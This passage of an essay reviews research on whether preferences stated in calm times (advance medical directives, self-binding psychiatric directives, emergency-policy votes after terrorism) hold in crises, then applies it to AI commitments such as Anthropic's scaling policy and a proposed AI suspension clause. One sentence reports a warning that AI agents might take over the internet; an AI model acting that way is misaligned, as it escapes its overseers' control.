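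Eleven years later, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients, and in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. All the patients were seriously ill, the group whose preferences Auriemma and colleagues had found to be more stable.

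The reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Murali and colleagues included only research published from 2014 onwards, so they looked at different studies. They also counted changes in where patients wanted to be cared for or to die, while Auriemma and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with the place of care. The largest difference is probably in how they measured stability. Auriemma and colleagues used the share of people whose preferences stayed the same, or the share of separate preferences that did. Murali and colleagues counted a patient's preferences as unstable after a single change at any point, and when a study gave several figures for change, they used the highest.

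The share of patients who have "changed at least once" rises with the number of interviews, even if patients become no more changeable, because each interview gives them another chance to switch. Suppose that 15% of patients give a different answer from one interview to the next, and that everyone is equally likely to switch each time. After two interviews, 15% have changed at least once. After four, 39% have (1 − 0.85³), and after seven, 62% have (1 − 0.85⁶). But only 44% would give a different answer at the seventh interview from the one they gave at the first, because some of those who switched have switched back.

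Simple mistakes add up in the same way. If a patient never changes her mind but misunderstands the question 5% of the time, she has about a 10% chance of appearing to change it over two interviews, and about a 30% chance over seven.

Murali and colleagues found that the share of patients who changed their preferences rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional assessment (margin of error 2 to 12 points), while the length of follow-up made no clear difference. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) show changes accumulating over repeated assessments of a single group in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*. Of 104 patients whom doctors expected to live six months or less, 19% had changed their preference after a month and 32% had changed at least once by the end of the study. In contrast, *Stability over time in the preferences of older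 persons for life-sustaining treatment* reports that 86% were unchanged in a Spanish study of 85 people who were asked only twice, 18 months apart.

Asking only twice has the opposite fault, because it misses any change that has reversed by the second interview. If the ADVANCE researchers had relied on their annual interviews, they would have found almost no effect of hospitalization. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. An annual survey could not detect such changes, but a doctor deciding whether to resuscitate someone would have to deal with them.

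A directive needs to match the answer the patient would give when doctors act on it. Neither review directly measures whether it does. Frequent interviews overstate the risk of a mismatch because they count changes that later reverse, while two interviews held when the patient is in good health may understate it. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should focus on preparing patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, which is one of several possible remedies.

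### What counts as a change

How stable preferences appear can depend as much on the wording of the question as on how often researchers ask it. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed frail older people in London for six months after an acute illness. Participants rated six aims of care, such as living longer, being comfortable and staying out of hospital, and picked the most important. The ratings were fairly stable. Depending on the aim, 61% to 86% of participants never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, and ratings of living longer were the least stable. But 82% changed their choice of most important aim at least once.

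Both results came from the same people, and they are compatible. Someone who rates comfort, independence and family as extremely important may have no firm view about which matters most, and their choice among them could depend on how their week has gone. A directive that records what a person cares about may therefore stay accurate longer than one that ranks those things or picks a single treatment.

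Etkind and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the participants at length and found that they were poor at predicting whether their preferences would change. Some expected their preferences to stay the same but gave different answers from one questionnaire to the next, while others expected a change that didn't occur. The group was small, but few other studies compare patients' expectations about their preferences with whether those preferences later changed.

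*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) found almost no self-reported change in preferences. The Dutch researchers sent questionnaires over six years to people who already had a directive. Among those who had recently been through an event such as an illness or bereavement, about 97% said their views were unchanged or had become stronger.

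There are two reasons to be careful with this figure. The participants belonged to a right-to-die association or a Christian patients' association, and people who join such groups are likely to hold firm views. Participants also had to judge for themselves whether their views had changed, and people who have forgotten their earlier opinion will report no change. In each period of about 18 months, only 1 to 2% of the right-to-die members who had been through such an event said their views had changed, but 6 to 10% amended their directive or wrote a new one. Some amendments may have been minor, such as naming a different relative to speak for the member.

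Patients sometimes change their minds for reasons other than a passing emotion. Murali and colleagues linked changes to depression, hopelessness and distress, but also to how well patients understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In terms of the voter's numerical example, these patients may have been wrong about the probability *p* rather than about how much each outcome mattered to them. The evidence on physical health is inconsistent. In one study, patients who felt worse were less likely to change where they wanted to die, while in another they were more likely to switch their preference to an institution.

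### Stable totals can hide individual change

Suppose that 60 of 100 people say they would want a certain treatment. A year later, 15 of those 60 have decided against it and 15 of the other 40 have decided in favour. The total is still 60, but 30 people have changed their minds, including more than a third of those who first refused.

In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared older Americans' survey answers from 2012 and 2018. The share who said they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were dying and in severe pain was 27.4% in 2012 and 27.0% in 2018. But of the 606 people who answered in both years, only 76% gave the same answer. For a second scenario, severe disability, the shares were 15.8% and 15.7%, and 86% of individuals gave the same answer both times.

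People who had refused treatment in 2012 were more likely to give the same answer six years later, as the findings of Auriemma and colleagues suggest. In the pain scenario, 86% of them did so, compared with 76% overall. If about 27% of the 606 people had accepted treatment in 2012, these figures imply that only about half of that group accepted it again. This estimate is rough because the national totals come from larger samples than the individual comparisons, but the disability scenario gives nearly the same result.

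Changes of mind that leave the average unchanged matter more for a directive than for a referendum. A directive concerns one patient, and a stable national average does not help her if her own preference has changed. A referendum adds everyone's votes together. If 60% of citizens supported the suspension clause in the calm year and 60% support it on the day, the law has as large a majority as before, even though 30 in every 100 citizens may have switched sides. It would still be wrong to say that 60% of citizens had correctly predicted what they would want, because if 15 switched each way, only 45 of the 60 original supporters would still support the clause.

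A frightening event might instead push everyone the same way, so that 20 people switch from no to yes and nobody switches from yes to no. Fewer people would have changed their answers than in the first example, but the number of yes answers would rise from 60 to 80. People fall ill at different times, so changes in patients' preferences can cancel out across a country. Changes are less likely to cancel out after an announcement that reaches every citizen on the same evening.

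### How healthy people rate life with an illness

A person may refuse a treatment in advance because she thinks life afterwards would hardly be worth living. Loewenstein and his co-authors cite a 1978 survey by Sackett and Torrance in which members of the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

Such a number can be read as an exchange rate. At 0.39, ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 years in full health, and at 0.56 they are worth 5.6. Suppose a man wants doctors to keep him alive only if his life will be worth at least half of a healthy one. If he shares the public's estimate of 0.39, he will refuse dialysis in his directive. If he then goes on dialysis anyway and comes to value his life at 0.56, as the patients do, he will be glad to have the treatment.

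The causes of the impact bias could explain much of this gap. Healthy people may picture the hours attached to a dialysis machine and overlook the rest of the week, or fail to foresee how well they would cope. But some of the gap may not be a forecasting error. The patients and the public were separate groups, and patients who found dialysis unbearable may have stopped treatment or died before anyone could ask them. Patients may also use the scale differently because their idea of a good day has changed. And if they have lowered their expectations, it is debatable whether their rating is more accurate than the public's.

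Patients who live with an illness, such as those on dialysis, value their lives more than healthy people expect, but patients just out of hospital want less treatment than they did when healthy. Timing may explain the difference, since dialysis patients have usually had months or years to adapt, while the ADVANCE participants had been home for two weeks. If so, a healthy person can underestimate both how much she will want to give up at first and how tolerable life with the same illness will be later.

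### What a ticked box can do

The research so far treats the calm preference as definite, though a later state may or may not alter it. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested how definite it is. They gave legally valid directives to 132 patients with incurable chest diseases. One version had the option to relieve pain and suffering already marked, another had the option to extend life marked, and a third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out anything they disagreed with.

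*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), a larger trial of the same idea, enrolled 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in the Philadelphia and Pittsburgh health systems. The table gives the share of patients who chose comfort among those who returned a completed form.

| Option already marked on the form | Halpern and colleagues | *Effect of default options* |
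|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

Patients received their forms at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. This implies that in the first trial, about 43 patients in 100 would choose comfort whichever form they received, 23 would not choose it on either form, and the other 34 would choose the option already marked. In the larger trial, about 26 in 100 would follow the marked option. Most patients therefore had preferences firm enough to resist a default, but a substantial minority chose differently depending on the form. Only about half to three quarters of patients returned their forms, and those who did not may have been even less certain.

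*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports the same effect in a similar experiment with cancer patients in China, who were much less inclined than American patients to choose comfort. On a form without a default, 16.3% chose comfort, while 32.6% kept it when it was already marked.

After the forms came back, Halpern and colleagues telephoned the patients, explained what the crosses were for, read out their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. The patients may have come to prefer what the form suggested. They may also have felt that a new directive was not worth the trouble, since it needed two witnesses or a notary.

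These results complicate the comparison between calm and later preferences. All the patients were in much the same state when they filled in their forms, but a pen mark changed the choices of up to a third of them. If a patient later wants something different, it may not be because fear or pain changed her preference; she may never have had a settled one.

The larger trial found no difference between the groups in time spent out of hospital, quality of life, place of death or the cost of hospital care over a typical follow-up of 18 months. Perhaps few patients reached the point where their directive applied, or families and doctors made the decisions on some other basis.

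### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Unlike most people who write advance directives, people with bipolar disorder have experienced the state they are planning for. Their illness comes in episodes, and between episodes they can look back on what they wanted while manic and plan for the next time. A patient who writes a self-binding directive expects to resist it when the time comes, so what she thinks after she recovers is a better test of her choice than her resistance during the episode.

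For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues asked people on a British charity's mailing list whether it was a good idea for an advance plan to stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% said yes and 10% said no. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of them said that illness distorted their thinking. One supporter, recalling a past detention, wrote that "it is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

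Many respondents knew what they were agreeing to, since about a third had been compulsorily detained at least once, including 36% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents. Detention had evidently not turned most of them against compulsion. The survey still has weaknesses. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, the question opened by saying that some people think the idea is good, and anyone who answered while well was judging a hot state from a cold one. Of the 65 opponents who explained themselves, 26 said their thinking during an episode was valid. A survey can't answer the philosophical question of whose wishes should bind in such a case.

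Laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to allow self-binding directives. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues studied the Netherlands in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). The country has had a law on these directives since 2008 and replaced it with a new version in 2020. Dutch doctors can normally impose care only when a patient faces serious harm. A self-binding directive lets the patient choose an earlier point, such as the first signs of mania after she stops taking her medication. A court must still authorise the treatment. Few patients have written a directive, and doctors rarely use one to impose care.

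van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most described it as a way of keeping some control over their treatment. One patient said that having her own plan made compulsory care less humiliating than a measure the institution had imposed: "I felt less small." Some participants thought that a directive could even make compulsion unnecessary, because it reminded patients of what they had wanted and persuaded them to accept treatment voluntarily. None of the participants raised the objections common among ethicists, for instance that a directive leaves no room for a real change of mind. But the researchers found the patients through professionals who worked with these directives, and three of the seven were employed in mental health care, so people with bad experiences were probably missing. Interviews in Germany, described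 in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, add the views of patients and families in a country where such directives are not enforceable.

The complaints in the Dutch interviews were mostly practical, and several would apply to any choice that others have to carry out. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she admitted it was hard to say when ordinary excitement became the start of an episode. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill. The staff had seen the patient the day before and thought she was fine, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

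Delay was the other problem. A patient can deteriorate within a couple of days, but the court procedure takes much longer. In one case everyone agreed that treatment should start at once, but the court did not decide within the three days a nurse had expected. In another, a woman had used her directive to request medication as soon as she was admitted. She waited a week because the team that treated her at home had not told the ward about the directive.

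## How fear and anger change support for emergency policies

Unlike a patient who writes a self-binding directive, a citizen who votes for an emergency law chooses for everyone, and her vote will almost never decide the result. Voting also does not end her fear, whereas a nervous student can end his by refusing to dance. Emotion might therefore affect political choices less than private ones. It might also affect them more, because a voter who follows her mood bears almost none of the consequences of her own mistake.

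To find out how fear and anger change support for emergency policies, researchers have to induce or measure an emotion and then ask people about policy. Most of these studies concern terrorism, and many date from the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### A national experiment on fear and anger

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, tested a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) describe the procedure in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. In November 2001, participants answered questions at home through internet-connected televisions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an anger, fear or sadness condition. Participants wrote about what made them angriest, most afraid or saddest about the September 11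 attacks, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. The anger clip featured people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear clip warned of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness clip featured a pregnant widow. Participants then estimated the chance of events in the next 12 months, such as being hurt in a terrorist attack or catching flu.

Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Emotions people already felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), participants put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. In a representative sample, the two averages should have matched,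 and both were far too high.

ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that, after accounting for political leanings, anger raised support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, and fear raised support for a conciliatory foreign policy.

Lerner and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects, based on appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that the way an emotion makes people judge one situation carries over to others. Fear goes with feeling uncertain and powerless, so a frightened person sees more danger in other situations too, whereas anger goes with feeling certain and in control. In a follow-up study, anger also seems to have made people more optimistic about government action. Fischhoff warned in Medical News Today (2005) that citizens who let themselves be angered may overestimate the chances that anti-terror programmes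 will succeed.

The experiment found that fear and anger affect people's views differently, but it had no calm group, so we can't tell how far either emotion moves people from what they would want when calm. The clips differed in content as well as emotion, so a warning about anthrax might have raised estimates of risk simply by reminding people of anthrax. The results for emotions people already felt make that explanation less likely, though those results are correlational.

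### Seeing a danger and feeling anxious

Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, separated the belief that a danger exists from the anxiety it causes. They surveyed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about further attacks, and anxiety mainly by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. The two measures were correlated (0.57), but 86% of people were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, while only 31% had felt scared sometimes or very often.

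The table gives Huddy and colleagues' estimates of the difference in policy support, in percentage points, between otherwise similar people with low and high levels of each reaction.

| Policy | Perceived threat | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Military action in Afghanistan | +21 | −14 |
| A leading American role in world affairs | +24 | −14 |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
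| A national identity card | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | +16 | +7 (not significant) |

Huddy and colleagues explain the split over military action by arguing that anxious people try to avoid personal risk. Anxious people saw war as a danger to themselves because it could provoke more attacks at home. They were less worried about surveillance because most Americans assumed the government would be watching somebody else.

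Huddy and colleagues had thought that anxiety might also increase support for domestic security measures, but they found no reliable sign of it. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, a book covering public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, concludes instead that anxiety increases support for protective policies, including some that could harm democracy. The disagreement may be small, because the estimates for the identity card and for monitoring in Huddy and colleagues' survey were positive, though too uncertain to count as evidence of an effect.

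A survey like this can't establish that anxiety caused opposition to war. The interviewers asked about feelings towards "the terrorist attacks and the U.S. response", so some people may have felt anxious because they disliked the response. Huddy and colleagues checked this by asking the same people again almost a year later, this time only about terrorists. More anxious people were still more likely to oppose war, now in Iraq. This removes the wording problem, but a third factor could still explain both the anxiety and the opposition.

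Anxious people were also about 17 percentage points less likely to answer at least three of four questions on Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden correctly, although they watched slightly more television news. An anxious citizen could likewise follow news of a suspension all day and still misunderstand what the investigators had found.

Perceived threat and anxiety fell fairly quickly until the New Year, but support for security policies did not. This complicates the idea that such support lasts only as long as the emotions behind it. Either the emotions had contributed little to the overall level of support, or people kept opinions they had formed while alarmed.

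### How large the effects are

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, the largest review of this research, combines 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, 0.131 with conservative views and 0.090 with rallying behind the nation and its leaders. It would move a person who had felt neutral about illegal immigrants about 7 points towards dislike on a scale from 0 to 100.

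These effects are small, and they were smaller in the stricter studies. For conservative views, the average correlation was 0.178 in studies that measured or induced an emotion, but 0.072 in studies that compared people who had been exposed to a particular attack with people who had not. Even small effects can still decide a vote. If half of the public would support a restrictive law in ordinary times and opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.072 between exposure and support would raise support to about 56%, and one of 0.131 would raise it to about 60%.

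The September 2001 attacks also seem to have had an unusually large effect on opinion. The average rally effect was 0.224 in studies of those attacks and 0.061 in other studies. The results of Lerner and colleagues and of Huddy and colleagues may therefore be near the upper end of how much emergencies change opinion. Only 7% of the studies followed opinion over time, so how long the effects last is unclear. For hostility to outsiders, the correlation was less than half as large when at least a day separated the two measurements.

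Later attacks have still changed opinions. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used responses to an online voting guide that thousands of British people were filling in each day when the London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019 took place. Support for restrictive security policies rose after both attacks. This is better evidence of cause than most surveys offer, because the timing of the attacks was unrelated to who was using the guide, although an attack might change who used it afterwards.

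Godefroidt's averages do not separate fear from anger. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people and concludes that anger is the main cause of conservative shifts after terrorism, and that these shifts are fairly narrow. If so, a dangerous event with nobody to be angry at might change opinion less than a terrorist attack does, or change it differently.

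### Why there is no single hot state

The calm voter in the numerical example supports the suspension because she would lose 10 units from it, compared with an expected loss of 15 from keeping the systems running (a probability *p* of 0.3 of losing 50). If an event makes her afraid and her fear raises *p* to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 25 and she supports the suspension more strongly. If the same event makes her angry instead and her anger lowers *p* to 0.15, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and she would rather keep the systems running.

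Her vote also depends on what she thinks the policy is for. Lerner and colleagues linked support for deportation to anger, but Godefroidt cites work by Skitka and colleagues that links it to fear. Both results make sense because deportation can serve as a punishment or a precaution, and so can a suspension. If an angry voter thinks punishing the companies is worth 5 units, she would count the suspension as a net loss of 5. That is less than the 7.5 she expects to lose by carrying on, so she would support it after all.

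She would need someone to blame, and anger may help her find them. In another national experiment after the attacks, reported in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that anger led people to suggest more causes for them than sadness did. People may want the suspension extended if they blame the companies, but they may resent a law that switches off their own country's systems if they blame a foreign saboteur.

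Fear's effect on votes is no easier to predict. If anxious people avoid whatever looks dangerous to them personally, their votes will depend on whether having the systems looks more dangerous than not having them, and nobody voting in the calm year knows whether it will.

None of these studies asked calm people to predict which policies they would want when frightened or angry. They show that emotion changes political preferences, usually modestly, but not that people fail to foresee the change. A voter who knows that anger makes her punitive could allow for it. The experiments on private choices suggest that she would adjust too little, but this inference extends findings about dancing and mugs to public policy.

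### Calm officials and distressed citizens

Officials also have to predict how other people will react. People usually start such predictions by imagining themselves in the situation, so a calm official's forecast depends on how well she can imagine being afraid.

People use themselves as a guide to what others feel even when they have little relevant experience. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings either of Tom, who had been treated for testicular cancer, or of Sheila, whose son nearly died at birth. The students then rated how far they had put themselves in that person's place, from −3 (not at all) to +3. Men averaged 1.73 for Tom and 0.98 for Sheila, while women averaged 1.27 for Tom and 2.17 for Sheila. On average, then, even students who could never have the experience said they had imagined themselves having it. About half of the students named something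 similar from their own lives, such as a serious flu, a boyfriend's infidelity or an unfair grade. Similarly, a minister who once spent a weekend without electricity might think she knows what a 90-day suspension would be like.

The torture experiments in *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren et al., 2011) are the closest test of this problem in public policy. Participants in mild discomfort were more likely to call an interrogation method torture, which could mean that they exaggerated the pain or that comfortable participants underestimated it. Nordgren and colleagues addressed this question in a fourth experiment and attributed the difference to underestimation by comfortable participants.

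Legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is, and people who are not in pain tend to underestimate its severity. McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein therefore argue that American interrogation policy and international law define torture too narrowly. By their argument, even conscientious officials would underestimate the pain.

The direction of the mistake is less clear for an official who administers the suspension clause. She will keep the suspension in place longer than people can bear if she underestimates how hard it is to go without a service, but she will lift it while they still want protection if she underestimates how frightened they are of the systems. The experiment in which fresh workers misjudged tired ones suggests that clear information about other people's situation would not be enough to correct her.

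Memory could add to the problem. *Immediacy bias in emotion perception* (Van Boven, White and Huber, 2009) found that people judge their present emotions to be more intense than earlier ones, including their reactions to descriptions of terrorist threats. An official who was frightened on the day of the announcement may remember a month later that she was only concerned, and conclude that the public overreacted. This is a guess, because the delays in the experiments were much shorter than a month, and in some only 20 minutes.

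### Errors that cancel in a vote and errors that do not

A referendum combines millions of voters' forecasts, and the errors in them can cancel out only if they run in different directions. Similarly, patients' changes of mind can leave a national total unchanged when they offset one another.

Suppose that 1,000 citizens vote on the suspension clause. When the event comes, 550 of them will want the suspension and 450 will not. If everyone has a 20% chance of wrongly predicting what they will want, about 110 future supporters will vote no and about 90 future opponents will vote yes. The clause gets about 530 votes and passes, as it should if the aim is to match what the majority will want. Now suppose that only the future supporters make mistakes, because calm people underestimate how much a frightening event would make them want protection. Again 110 of them vote no, but no future opponents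 vote yes. The clause gets 440 votes and fails, even though the majority will want the suspension and fewer people made mistakes than before (110 instead of about 200).

These voters all made the same mistake because they were calm, even if they did not influence one another. Adding more calm voters would not correct it.

Voters' errors can also be correlated when nobody can predict their direction. Suppose each citizen typically misjudges the value of a suspension by 10 units in either direction. With *n* voters and a correlation of ρ between any two voters' errors, the typical error in their average judgement is 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). For a million voters with independent errors (ρ = 0), this is 0.01 units. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 3.2 units, about the same as for ten voters with independent errors. A vote counts people for and against instead of averaging their judgements,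 but an error of that size could still reverse a close result.

Some evidence suggests that people's emotions in an emergency are linked. Kim (2010), in *The Role of Perceived Collective Anger and Fear on Policy Support*, found that Americans who thought most of their compatriots were angry about September 11 were more likely to support military intervention and restrictions on immigration. Their own anger accounted for much of this link. This is a correlation, and angry people may simply assume that everyone else is angry too. But if anger does spread from person to person, a vote held soon after an emergency would reflect far fewer independent judgements than there are voters.

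Fear and anger might partly offset each other if the public were divided between them. But that division would depend on media coverage, which everyone shares. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, coverage of the attacks produced anger in some instances and fear in others. If every channel leads with the same pictures, one emotion may dominate.

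## Would calm commitments about AI match what citizens want in an emergency?

An emergency involving AI could frighten or anger a whole country at once, as the September 2001 attacks did. It could also take away a service that people use every day, which terrorist attacks rarely do. Whether a commitment made in calm times would still suit citizens depends partly on whether they mostly feel fear, anger or the loss of that service. It also depends on who made the commitment, and so far citizens have made almost none of the commitments about AI.

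### The commitments that existed by late 2026

Most advance commitments about AI come from the companies that develop it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to write and publish them.

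Anthropic's policy originally went further and implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus.

Anthropic's commitments had never been very strict. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund themselves had thought the company was unlikely ever to pause.

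Anthropic's revision of its policy was probably not a case of a calm preference giving way in a hot state. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. These reasons involve new information and changed circumstances, and the company revised the policy before it reached the higher levels of risk. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Executives may feel that kind of competition as an urgent threat, but we can't tell from their public explanations whether they did. The episode is better evidence that a commitment may not last until the event it was written for.

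Anthropic did keep a cheaper commitment when it activated its third level of safeguards for some models in May 2025. It says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the third level proved feasible at reasonable cost. The suspension clause would cost far more to honour, so this success is only mildly encouraging.

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to talk about slowing down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

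The firm promises from Anthropic and OpenAI fell far short of a pause. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei listed a full pause as the hardest of his proposals to achieve and made it depend on agreement between governments, which is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter, which asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing down, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains. The letter did not commit anyone to using those tools.

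The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it little chance of passing Congress. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no triggering event, so the pause would presumably start once the law took effect. The ban itself is closer to an advance choice, because it covers systems that may not exist yet, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any that appeared. But the sponsors presented the bill two weeks after Coxon's resignation, when Congress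 was far from calm about AI.

None of these commitments came from a popular vote. Companies wrote the frameworks, and legislators wrote the laws and the bill. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan, saying a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes experts who think the two companies want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

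Citizens have been able to express a view mainly through polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents could easily support standards without giving anything up, so the result doesn't show whether they would accept 90 days without a service they use. For most existing commitments, we can't compare what citizens want later with what they wanted when calm, because nobody asked them in enough detail beforehand.

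### Fear, rivalry and indifference

The alarm about AI in September 2026 came closest to the fear the suspension clause might produce, although warnings caused most of it. Amodei wrote that AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz reports that people were panicking about doom scenarios and that legislators begged the Speaker to keep the House in session. This is a journalist's impression, and nobody had measured the public's fear. After the September 2001 attacks, far more Americans were concerned about another attack than had felt scared, so widespread concern about AI may also involve less fear than it seems to.

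A dangerous event could also make competing with rivals feel more urgent. People who want a suspension when they think about the danger may want it lifted when they imagine a foreign competitor using those 90 days to catch up. Amodei himself wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would just let adversaries catch up.

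Ordinary Americans seem to care less about competing with foreign rivals, at least when nothing has happened. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These answers might change if the confirmed event were a foreign attack. A voter who gives little thought to rivals when calm could then be surprised by how much she cares about them, while an official who thinks about them every day might not be.

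The event might also produce no hot state at all. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, describes people who read a warning about human extinction and then, within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email. The post cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These results are compatible with people having grown used to the danger, but they can't establish it because the survey measured beliefs and not emotions.

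Habituation would create a different mismatch. Suppose a man votes for the clause because he expects to be terrified when the official body makes its announcement. By then he has heard similar warnings for years and feels almost nothing. He may still think the suspension is right, but he won't defend it as hard as he expected, and a small group of annoyed users could have more influence than he does.

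### Two withdrawals

The suspension clause could affect many people, since OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The clause covers only the most capable systems, so users would lose less if less capable ones stayed available. Two real withdrawals give some idea of how people and institutions react.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) found the next day that many people on a ChatGPT forum were very unhappy about losing it. Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) reports that the company reversed its decision for paying customers after a few days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) confirms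 the removal and return.

These users still had ChatGPT, with a newer model in it. They wanted the particular model they were used to, much as the students in the ownership experiments wanted more money for a mug once they owned it. Their complaints show attachment, but they are weak evidence of how citizens would see a suspension. Complaints come from the people who mind most. These users were also customers responding to a product change, and nobody had told them that GPT-4o was dangerous, so they had no safety benefit to weigh against their loss. And because OpenAI gave in so quickly, we can't know whether they would have got used to the new model, as the research on losing money suggests they might.

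The second withdrawal was more like the suspension clause. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

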